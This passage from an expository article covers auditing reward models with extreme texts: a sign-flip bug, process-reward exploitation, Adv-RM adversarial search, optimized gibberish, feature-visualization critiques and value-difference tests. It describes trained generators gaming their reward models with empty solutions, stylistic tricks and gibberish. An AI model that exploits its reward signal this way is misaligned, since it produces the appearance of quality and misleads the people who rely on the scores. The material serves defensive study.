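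A bug introduced during a rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Training therefore pushed the score down while keeping the writing close to natural language, as a deliberate search for readable low-scoring answers would. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was continuing. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which announced the work, gives the same account and describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

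The accident was much more informative than a list of low-scoring tokens would have been. Nonsense is an easy way to get a low score, which is why code fills so much of the lists and strings described earlier. The KL penalty discourages nonsense, which leaves bad text that a language model can write fluently. The accident also showed a behavior rather than just which words score low, since the model turned any opening into the same kind of passage.

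It also gives some idea of which kind of bad text training reaches first. Training led to explicit text rather than the misery or violence one might have expected from a task about happiness. Explicit text evidently offered a lower score for the same KL divergence, was easier to reach, or both. Here, too, the low score probably comes from a particular line of the instructions, which singled out explicit text. The reference model had also trained on a collection of books that presumably contains some explicit scenes, which may have made such text easier to reach.

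The reward model's low scores for explicit text followed the instructions, so the accident is evidence of something the model had learned correctly, and of how easily a sign error can put that knowledge to the opposite use. But this was a single unplanned run, and the researchers published no samples or scores from it. They called the output "maximally bad" based on their impression of it, and nobody checked whether some other kind of text would have scored even lower.

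### Two process reward models, two kinds of empty success

Real improvements are easier to tell from false ones in mathematics, because problems have known answers. After their gradient search, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on AIME 2024 problems. They rewarded it only with the score from a process reward model and tracked how often its final answers were right.

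| | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after training | Above 0.8, from about 0.1 | 1.0, within 100 training steps |
| Accuracy | At most 3–4% | 0% |
| What the generator wrote | Elaborate, wrong reasoning | One sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

An accuracy of 3–4% is about one problem in 30. The generator was probably too small to solve many AIME problems whatever its reward, so the low accuracy is not evidence that training made it worse at mathematics. The Skywork result shows that the score can rise from near the bottom of its range to near the top with almost no gain in correct answers. Easier problems, which the generator could sometimes solve, would have better tested whether training with the reward model can improve accuracy.

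The Qwen result follows partly from the scoring rule. A solution gets the score of its worst step, so adding a step can't raise the score if the earlier steps' scores stay the same. The sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" is a normal way to begin a solution and makes no mathematical claim, so the reward model may be right that it contains no error. Treating a lack of errors as success contributed to the failure as much as anything the network learned. In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues removed the question and rescored the solution, and the Qwen model's scores fell by only 0.07 on average. When scores depend so little on the question, the same sentence could score well on any problem.

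For the Skywork model, the researchers tested how much of the higher score came from style. They rephrased the generator's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition while keeping the mathematics the same. If the reward model were responding to the reasoning, the score should barely change.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained generator, rephrased | 0.472 |
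| From the trained generator | 0.641 |

Training raised the average by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the 43% to style and the rest to content. "Content" here means whatever survives rephrasing, which could include length, layout or many equations, so it doesn't measure sound reasoning.

The 43% figure also rests on the assumption that rephrasing does not lower scores in general. In an earlier test, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average, which supports the assumption. But that test used the larger, seven-billion-parameter Skywork model, while the generator was trained against the smaller one. Rephrasing the untrained model's solutions and scoring them with the smaller model would have been a closer comparison.

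If the two Skywork models behave alike, the contrast between 0.02 and 0.169 is the most useful finding for an auditor. Rewording ordinary solutions would have suggested that style hardly affects the reward model's scores. Training led the generator to particular phrasings that the reward model scores more highly, but ordinary solutions contain them too rarely to reveal the bias.

### Looking for answers on which two reward models disagree

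Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and a generator trained on the score alone may write good answers as well as bad ones. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to look for the bad ones. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a generator to

maximize R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x).

R₁ is the score from the reward model under study, R₂ is the score from the other reward model, and the threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores below T(x) receives R₁ minus a large constant, so the generator first has to learn to score above the threshold. The researchers rescaled both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

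The weight λ is large, between 8 and 12. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, an answer that scores 2 on both models gets a reward of −18, while one that scores 0.5 on the first and −2 on the second gets 20.5. The generator therefore gains far more by lowering the second score than by raising the first. Adv-RM in effect searches for answers that the second model scores very low, among those that the first scores above average. The answers it finds are seriously misjudged, but they may score far below the first model's highest-scoring texts.

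After training, Bukharin and colleagues keep only answers that clear the threshold and on which the two models' scores differ unusually widely. The weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ must be more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. If the differences are normally distributed, about one ordinary answer in 40 would exceed this cutoff.

The Adv-RM study used a third, gold reward model to check whether disagreement between the other two indicates a poor answer. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was practically zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers, but −0.70 among answers from the Adv-RM generator. Small disagreements are thus mostly noise, and only large ones suggest that something is wrong with an answer.

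In this artificial setting, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data. An attack passed the strict test if the target scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. Leaving out the threshold reduced its success rate on the training prompts from 93% to zero, and weighting the two models equally reduced it to 16%.

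The researchers then attacked three of the best public reward models. Four people, who did not know which method had produced each answer, judged 50 examples from each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the generator's answer to another answer but the judges preferred the other answer.

| Reward model | What it wrongly rewarded | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, continued too long |
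|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | No punctuation | 79% | 18% |

AI judges mostly agreed with the people. The main exception was Llama 405B, which counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successes. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the bad answers may fool AI judges too. The flaws were fairly specific to each reward model. Answers that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak.

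The last column of the table helps predict what RLHF will do. It shows results for a generator that the researchers trained on the score alone, for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In the artificial setting, its answers passed the strict test on only about 1% of test prompts. They were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Adv-RM thus finds flaws in a reward model that ordinary training may not reach, at least within a few hundred steps. The ordinary generator's output is therefore more useful to read first for predicting what a chatbot will learn.

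A second reward model also cannot reveal errors that it shares with the first. Two models trained on the same data in a different order will probably share any bias that is common in the data. Even reward models from different developers may share biases, since those that Christian and colleagues compared agreed more with one another than with people. For example, if both models score terms for groups too low, they will not disagree about an answer because it avoids such terms.

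*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) pairs a generator, the "Hacker", with a second network, the "Auditor", which reads the reward model's internal state. The difference between that state for a chosen answer and for a rejected one gives a direction that represents what people prefer. A Hacker answer is suspect if it scores above the chosen answer but moves the internal state in a different direction. This avoids treating every high-scoring answer as a cheat, but it assumes that the direction reflects real quality, which may be false if the preference data are biased.

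### Retraining on the answers found

An answer found this way can serve as training data if it really is bad. Bukharin and colleagues used each such answer as the rejected answer in a preference pair. The preferred answer was an ordinary one to the same prompt that the target reward model had scored above average. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one too. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

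Language models trained against the new reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. In the artificial setting, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The whole procedure took 672 hours of computing on a single high-end GPU, three times as much as ordinary RLHF.

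A much simpler method, which trains the reward model to reject answers taken from other prompts and needs no search, also did well. Training was more stable with Adv-RM, so the search helped, but part of the benefit seems to come from showing the reward model almost any kind of bad answer missing from its original data. Adding many more than 1,000 Adv-RM pairs made the results worse. The researchers suspect that the answers are too alike, which would fit a trained generator's tendency to repeat a few patterns.

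No person checks the new pairs before training. If the second reward model is wrong about an answer, retraining teaches the first model the same mistake. The success rates in the table suggest that such mistakes would be rare for the Skywork model but could affect about one pair in five for the largest model, although some of the failures in the table may be ties.

The attack's failure after two rounds is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that nobody had tested Adv-RM's retrained models against standard attacks such as gradient-guided token swaps. In their experiments, training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Combining methods worked better, and it also led to less exploitation of the score in RLHF. They allowed up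 to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each, because a weaker search could make reward models look more robust than they were.

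## Checking whether an extreme text is typical or an artifact

Searches for extreme texts often end in text that no chatbot would normally write, and even a readable result may get its score from a quirk specific to that text. How much an extreme text reveals about the reward model depends on the sense in which it is typical. It is *likely* if the reference model would write something like it fairly often. It is *representative* if whatever makes its score extreme also affects the scores of ordinary answers. It is *reachable* if a language model trained against the reward model would learn to write it.

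A text often has one of these properties without the others. The original model would almost never have written OpenAI's overtrained summaries, with their "thoghtwise" and "pls halp", but training produced them once the KL penalty was weak enough. "LIFE" with two asterisks in front is an unlikely answer, yet it may be representative if the reward model also gives higher scores to bold type in ordinary replies. The top answer among 16 samples is fairly likely by construction, but its score may come from an error that affects hardly any other answer. Adv-RM found answers that reward models score very inaccurately but that ordinary training seldom produced.

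An artifact here is an extreme text that is neither likely nor representative, so it reveals little about how the reward model scores everyday text. It is still a practical problem for anyone who trains a language model on the scores if that model can learn to produce it.

### Objections from vision research

Geirhos and colleagues first built networks whose visualizations are false. They took Inception-V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that classifies photographs, and added a few units, including a detector that tells photographs from synthetic images. One rewired unit responds to feathers in photographs but to donuts in synthetic images. A search that starts from noise therefore ends in a picture of a donut, although the unit ignores donuts in photographs. They gave every unit in the last layer a false visualization this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

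Another design did not need a detector. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the level photographs produce. In a different network, this gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy.

The two designs prove that a unit's response to optimized images can be unrelated to its response to photographs, though nobody expects such a network to arise by accident. The researchers then looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified Inception-V1. They used the units in the last layer because each represents a known class, such as "cat". If a visualization of "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

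They measured this on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The visualizations scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. In the layers that scored about 0, a visualization of a cat was no more similar to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza was. Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since those respond to edges and textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

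An auditor with access to a reward model's internals could run the same comparison, using ordinary high-scoring answers in place of the cat photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a mismatch is a reason to distrust the visualization, but a match does not prove that it is trustworthy.

They also prove a limit on how well extremes can predict other values. Suppose someone knows a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them, and wants to predict its value for a new input. Guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, because for every network there is another with the same extremes and very different values in between. The extremes also can't guarantee a correct guess about whether the new value is closer to the highest or the lowest. Both results also hold for some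 much simpler functions, including increasing ones.

The one-token scores of the 3B Llama reward model run from −11.43 to 3.36. Someone who knew only those two tokens and their scores could guess −4.0 for any other token and be wrong by up to 7.4 points, which corresponds to odds of more than 1,000 to 1. But the theorem concerns what can be guaranteed even for the worst-case network. An auditor who saw "LOVE" near the top of the list and guessed that "love" also scores well would be right, although no theorem ensures it. Experiments are needed to show how informative extremes are in practice.

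The real inputs that score highest can also mislead. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained an image classifier so that different photographs activated its units most strongly, while its predictions stayed nearly the same. In one version, photographs of goldfish filled some or all of the top ten places for many units in a layer. The synthetic visualizations barely changed, and one still suggested cats when most of the top photographs showed goldfish.

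Further down, the ranking of photographs was more stable. The average Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.65, so about 83 in 100 pairs of photographs kept their order. The top ten had therefore become a poor guide to how the units responded to most photographs. Nanfack and colleagues did not try to alter the synthetic images, so the experiment provides no evidence that synthetic images are harder to manipulate. Because the attack was deliberate, the experiment also doesn't show how often natural and synthetic extremes disagree in ordinary networks.

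### How well people predict from extreme examples

If extreme examples explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to something new. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with ten participants. Each saw images that activate a unit of Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% of the time when they were photographs, and they answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without examples, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance.

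The synthetic images clearly helped, but the photographs, included only as a baseline, helped more. The test may favor photographs because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats real inputs. The same reasoning applies to reward models if the aim is to predict how they score ordinary answers. The 92% figure is close to a best case, though, because each pair of test photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range.

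A follow-up with 23 participants compared ways of presenting the examples. When shown a single strongly exciting image, participants were right 73% of the time for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images. When shown nine images from each end of the range, they were right 91% of the time for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. An auditor should therefore read several texts from each end of the range, and expect the extra examples to help more with real answers than with synthetic texts.

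Synthetic images might still be better at separating causes from things that merely accompany them, which is the main advantage that *Feature Visualization* claims for them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. The experimenters took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a different patch covered. Participants had to choose the copy that would excite the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should pick the copy with the eyes visible.

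| Examples that people saw | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | About 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other forms | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthetic images had no real advantage, even for two of the researchers, who took the test themselves. A simple rule that ignores the unit and always picks the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right 63% of the time. However, Zimmermann and colleagues covered patches of only one size, and if a patch hides both the eyes and the fur around them, we can't tell which of the two matters.

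*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) also found that photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, and this held for every network it tested. One of these networks was trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, which should make its visualizations less noisy. People did better with its synthetic images than with those of the ordinary version, but photographs were still far more helpful.

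### What synthetic extremes are good for

Real examples also have a limitation, because they cannot show how a model responds to something they do not contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in an image classifier. One fault made the network more likely to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. A user could not discover this fault from test photographs that contain no forks.

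The researchers then used nine methods to construct images that trigger the faults, and asked 100 people per method to pick the real trigger from eight options. Several methods clearly beat the 12.5% expected from guessing, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. One standard form of feature visualization did not convincingly succeed. Planted faults tend to be unusually strong, so real ones may be harder to find.

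One of the better methods for image networks started with synthetic patches constructed to cause a particular mistake. It then searched for pieces of real photographs that the network represents in a similar way, and tested which of those cause the mistake too. An auditor of a reward model could similarly take an optimized string, find real answers that produce a similar internal state, and check whether they also get surprising scores. If they do, the string has led the auditor to a fault that affects readable text.

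The experiments are easier to reconcile if we separate the two tasks. Real examples are better for predicting responses to ordinary inputs, while constructed ones can expose faults that no available example would trigger. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and combining them with real examples.

Another response to the criticism is to make the synthetic images less strange. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from a real photograph and penalizes changes that move the network's internal activations away from those the photograph produces. The resulting images did well on the comparison that ordinary visualizations failed. On average, their internal activations were closer to those of photographs of the target class than the photographs' activations were to one another. If the penalty was too weak, the images became more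 like ordinary visualizations, and if it was too strong, they hardly changed from the original photograph.

It is less certain whether people learn more from these images. In a small test, participants were right 58.4% of the time with them, 55.9% with photographs and 50.3% with no examples. *Feature Accentuation* reports a statistically significant advantage, but the 2.5-point gap between the images and photographs is only half the standard error of either figure.

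The equivalent for text is to start from a real answer and limit how far the search can move from it. The edits then show what would raise that answer's score, but they don't explain its current score. For example, when the researchers strengthened "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed a lot, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original.

The best defense of visualizations may be a case where other evidence confirmed them. *Feature Visualization* suggested that some units in Inception-V1 detect curves, and *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested such units with artificial images that varied the curve's radius, color, brightness and texture. The researchers also sorted photographs by how strongly they excited each unit. Those that excited it weakly showed edges and angles, which is roughly what should weakly excite a curve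 detector. An auditor can look for the same pattern in reward scores. If the top text scores highly because it is warm, for example, answers with middling scores should be moderately warm.

### High-scoring gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* gives a clear example of extreme texts that are unlikely, and includes controls that help interpret them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to produce high-scoring text, with no pressure to keep it readable. The resulting texts don't answer any question and consist of repeated fragments from several languages mixed with scraps of code.

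The researchers ran two variants of the search, A and B in the table, against two reward models from Skywork. The Llama-based model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a successor to the leaderboard that Christian and colleagues used. All scores are averages over the same 100 prompts, and the percentages are how often a text outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based model | Beats GPT-5 | Qwen-based model | Beats GPT-5 |
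|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Optimized nonsense, A | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Optimized nonsense, B | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even variant A's 16-point lead on the Llama-based model implies odds of about ten million to one that people would prefer the nonsense to GPT-5's answer. The averages are also not explained by a few lucky outputs. The researchers drew eight outputs for each prompt, and in variant B the lowest of the eight still averaged 42.8.

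The random tokens are the most important control. A reward model that overrated anything unfamiliar would score them highly, but the Llama-based model scored them about 21 points below GPT-5's answers. Variant B's output before training, which was already nonsense, is a further control. It averaged −18.2, and about 1% of the texts outscored GPT-5. The high scores therefore came from the search, not from the strangeness of the text.

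Those two kinds of nonsense also differ from each other by about 15 points, so a single random baseline does not show how a reward model treats strange text in general. This reward model correctly gives most nonsense a low score, but it scores particular patterns far too highly, and a persistent search can find them.

The researchers also cut variant A's texts short and scored the remaining pieces with the Llama-based model. The shortest pieces had negative scores. Pieces of up to 1,792 tokens stayed below GPT-5's average, and the score then jumped from about 7 to above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. The researchers conclude that the score depends on length. But cutting a text short also removes its ending, and the last 256 tokens might matter more than the total length. Scoring those tokens alone, or after 1,792 random ones, would help separate the two explanations. The researchers report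 the truncation test for only one variant and one reward model, so the jump may not be a general feature of such texts.

The search also succeeded against the Qwen-based model, which shows that the weakness is not unique to one network. But the researchers searched against each reward model separately, so their results do not show whether nonsense that one model overrates would also get a high score from the other. If it would not, a second reward model would be an effective defense against such texts.

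### When a rare text matters

The formula for the ideal trained model, introduced earlier, shows when a text's high score outweighs the KL penalty for being improbable:

P(y) = P_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here P_ref(y) is the text's probability under the reference model, r(y) is its score, and β is the weight on the KL penalty. Z, the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

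Let I be the text's improbability in nats, which is −log P_ref(y), and let A be its advantage, meaning its score minus the average score of the reference model's answers. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so Z is at least e^(average score/β). It follows that

P(y) ≤ e^(A/β − I).

A text can therefore make up a substantial share of the ideal model's output only if β is at most about A/I.

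The table applies this to three texts. For the gibberish and the three-token answer, it uses an assumed improbability of 10 nats per token. GPT-5's answers and "LOVE" stand in for the reference model's average answers. The middle row uses the measured probability of the string that Kwa and colleagues found by gradient search.

| Text | Advantage A | Improbability I (nats) | β must be below about |
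|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens of gibberish | 26 | 20,480 | 0.0013 |
| String found by Kwa and colleagues | 1.9 | 1,340 | 0.0014 |
| "LIFE" with asterisks and a full stop (three tokens) | 4.9 | 30 | 0.16 |

Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 or 0.03 for their summaries. At 0.1, the three-token answer gains 49 nats from its score and needs 30, so the ideal model could write it often. The gibberish gains 260 nats and needs more than 20,000. The comparison is rough because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores (doubling every score has the same effect as halving β). But even at 0.03, the gibberish falls short by a factor of more than 20.

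The assumption of 10 nats per token could also be wrong. A token picked at random from Llama 3's vocabulary would add almost 12 nats if the reference model gave every token the same probability. But optimized gibberish repeats itself, and a language model soon assigns high probability to a repeated fragment. At an average of 2 nats per token, β would still need to be below about 0.006, a fifth of 0.03.

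A text that meets the condition may still not become the ideal model's most likely output. As β falls, the ideal model also shifts toward the best ordinary answers, so an extreme text has to become more likely than those as well as the average ones.

On the other hand, extreme texts rarely come alone. If N different strings are equally improbable and have the same advantage, their probabilities add up, and the condition becomes

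A/β > I − log N.

If 1,000 strings are as good as the three-token answer, log N is 6.9 and the limit on β rises from 0.16 to 0.21. The gibberish may have a vast number of equivalents. Suppose half of its 2,048 tokens could each be any of 100 tokens without changing the score. That reduces the improbability by about 4,700 nats, but the limit rises only from 0.0013 to 0.0016.

At β = 0.1, a half-point preference for a stock phrase that many ordinary answers share influences the trained model far more than a 26-point preference for gibberish. Suppose the phrase appears in one answer in 100. Its improbability is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and the half point is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 nats. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the ideal model would use the phrase about 60% of the time.

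All this assumes a KL penalty and perfect training. When β is zero, as in the search for gibberish, no text is too improbable, and what matters is whether training can reach it. The first steps are easier for a search that starts from nonsense. Variant B began at −18.2 on the Llama-based model, so it could improve its score by moving to slightly better nonsense. A chatbot whose answers already score about 17 would probably have to produce lower-scoring text before it reached high-scoring gibberish.

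Training can sometimes lead a generator to meaningless text. The generator that Ziegler and colleagues trained without a penalty ended up repeating the same meaningless string. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* did not test whether ordinary RLHF would produce its texts, so we still don't know whether they can be reached without a deliberate search.

### A checklist

Six checks help show whether an extreme text is typical or an artifact. The one that takes the least compute is to calculate the text's negative log-likelihood under the reference model, both per token and in total. The per-token value shows whether the text looks like ordinary writing, and the total is the value to compare with A/β. A search with a fluency penalty already keeps the per-token value low, but the total can still be very large for a long text.

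Given the 15-point difference described above, the random-text baseline is more informative with more than one kind of nonsense, such as random tokens and an ordinary answer with its words shuffled. It also helps to shuffle the extreme text itself. If its score barely changes, the choice of tokens matters more than their order.

Repeating the search with several random seeds shows which features of a text come from the reward model and which come from one particular run. The auditor should compare the texts as well as the scores, because two runs can reach similar scores with entirely different texts.

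Truncation works best from both ends, to keep the effect of length separate from the effect of a particular ending. It also helps to truncate a few ordinary answers the same way and see how far their scores fall.

The second reward model should ideally have different training data and a different base model. The fair comparison is how far above or below ordinary answers to the same prompt each model scores the text.

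Finally, the auditor should read several of the highest-scoring answers in a large collection of real ones, several of the lowest-scoring, and some from the middle. If a feature appears in both the extreme text and the top real answers, a rewording test like the one Tiwari and colleagues used can show whether the feature affects the score.

| Check | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under the reference model | About as likely per token as sampled answers | Text of this kind could turn up in ordinary use |
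| | Far less likely | It matters for training only if A/β outweighs its total improbability, or if the penalty is zero |
| Random-text baseline | Random text also scores high | The reward model overrates strange text in general |
| | Random text scores low | The high score depends on a specific pattern |
| Several seeds | The texts share a feature | The feature probably affects the score |
| | The texts have nothing in common | No single text is a good description of what the model rewards |
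| Truncation | The score changes gradually | Many parts of the text contribute |
| | The score jumps at one point | It depends on the total length or on the part just added |
| Second reward model | It also scores the text high | The text is good, or the two models share an error |
| | It scores the text low | At least one model is wrong, and a person should read the text to decide which |
| Extremes of real data | The top real answers share the feature | The text is probably representative |
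| | They lack it | The text is an artifact, or it exposes a fault that the real answers never trigger |

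## Turning extreme texts into tested claims about the objective

Even an extreme text that looks typical is evidence about only a few answers to one prompt. To say something general about the reward model, an auditor has to turn the text into a claim that new evidence could refute. This takes four steps:

1. Describe what the extreme texts have in common, precisely enough for someone else to recognize it in a new text.
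2. Predict how the reward model will score texts that played no part in suggesting the pattern.
3. Test the prediction on ordinary answers that differ only in that respect.
4. Look for the cause, which could lie in the preference data, the language model that the reward model started from, or the training method.

The claim "warm answers score highly" can't be tested as worded, because two readers may disagree about which answers are warm. A fixed list of words avoids that problem, and the most thorough case so far used one.

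### From two words to a prediction

In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues followed up the contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" at the top of two reward models' one-token rankings. Two words can differ in many ways, so the researchers needed a description that covered more than these two, and they took one from psychology. Communion concerns relationships with others and includes words like "love", "family" and "friendship". Agency concerns individual goals and includes "freedom", "success" and "ability". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary of such words, which left the researchers little room to pick words that suited their hypothesis. (They did complete the dictionary's word stems by hand, because a stem like "win" also matches "winter".)

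The hypothesis was that reward models built from Llama favor agency words more than those built from Gemma do, and that the Gemma-based models favor communion words more. If so, both differences should reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing instead of the best. The reversal is the more demanding part of the prediction, because a model that scored agency words higher regardless of the question would rank them higher on both kinds of prompt, which would reveal little about values.

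Christian and colleagues tested this on the ten reward models from their first study. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time", and three ways of asking for a single word. Each model ranked 263 agency and communion words for every prompt. The differences were in the predicted direction on both kinds of prompt, with effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings are normally distributed, a random result from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61 times in 100. The difference is real but moderate, and much smaller than the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" suggests.

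On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore also put more communion words than agency words at the top. The evidence supports a comparison between the two families, but not the claim that Llama-based models rate freedom above love.

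A second dictionary, which sorts words by five moral concerns, shows why the negative ("worst thing") prompts are useful. On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt. Those three differences may therefore reflect which words a model accepts as an answer more than what it treats as good. An auditor who used only positive prompts would have reported all five as differences in values, although the evidence clearly supports only the difference for care.

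The test was not entirely independent of the observation that prompted it, because the hypothesis came from two of the ten models tested. Some of the other models share a developer, and the 54 prompts are close paraphrases of one another. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models could also differ in their preference data, a possibility that later parts of the study address.

### Looking for the difference in the base models

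A reward model starts as a language model, so the difference might exist before any preference training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns that appear in both models' vocabularies. They found the same pattern, including the reversal on negative prompts, in both the chat versions and the versions trained only to predict text, so the reward models' training data cannot be its only source.

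They also searched for the words that most distinguish the two language models. The formula for the ideal trained model also works backward. If training turned a model with probabilities p into one with probabilities q, the reward must have been

r(y) = β · log(q(y)/p(y)) + a constant.

The formula gives the reward for a hypothetical training run that turns Gemma into Llama. Ranking every token by log q − log p should then give the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens under this implicit reward.

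In practice the raw ratio fills both ends of the list with junk. Suppose Gemma gives a code fragment a probability of 10^(−12) and Llama gives it 10^(−8). The log ratio is 9.2. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.4, the log ratio is only 1.4. The fragment ranks far above "Freedom", although neither model would be likely to write it even once in a million answers. Christian and colleagues' remedy is to weight the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

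score = (p + q)/2 · (log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the fragment about 0.00000005. In extreme-text searches generally, a large difference matters little in text that no model involved would produce, which is also why a fluency penalty is useful.

With this weighting, "Freedom" had the highest score of any token in the comparison of the two small models. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a double asterisk. The list still contains fragments such as "Lib" and "Har", presumably the beginnings of "Liberty" and "Harmony". The researchers compared every pairing of seven Llama 3 and three Gemma 2 chat models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly grew with model size. That could mean larger models differ more in their values. But the weighted score also rises when a model puts more of its probability on a single answer, so greater certainty in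 larger models could produce the same trend.

To check the measure, Christian and colleagues planted a preference in a copy of Gemma 2 2B by training it to answer questions about the best thing with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". After training on 360 examples, the model answered each of nine unseen prompts with one of the ten words. The researchers then compared the altered model with the original using eight candidate measures. Four of them, including the weighted ratio, put all ten planted words in the top ten. When the format of the test prompts differed from that of the training data, the weighted ratio and a version weighted only by q tied for best. The researchers chose the weighted ratio because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

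This was an easy test because the planted preference was strong enough to dominate the model's answers and the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts. It also involved comparing two language models, so it does not show how well a search over a reward model's scores would recover a planted preference.

### Training new reward models on identical data

In the decisive experiment, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from both bases with the same data and settings. They used about 77,000 preferences from a Skywork dataset, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. They scored the vocabulary after every 1,000 training steps.

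The difference appeared again, so it does not depend on the Llama-based and Gemma-based models having learned from different preferences. On the Skywork data, the gap was widest at the start of training, narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. The words whose rankings changed most fit the hypothesis. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose and "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while in the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose.

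More data reduced the gap, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 preferences or more to overcome it. This estimate applies only to these two base models and this one contrast. A reward model built from a third language model, Qwen, favored communion even more strongly than Gemma's and still differed from the other two after training on 106,000 preferences. Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models from the developer of the original "LOVE" and "freedom" pair still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That developer's training method preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its values, but nobody has tested this separately.

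The new models' highest-scoring tokens are a useful warning. For the "greatest thing" prompt, the five highest in each model at the end of training on the Skywork data were:

| Base model | Five highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma | "Wonder", "sonder" (twice, in different forms), "Wonder" or a variant of it, "Possibility" |
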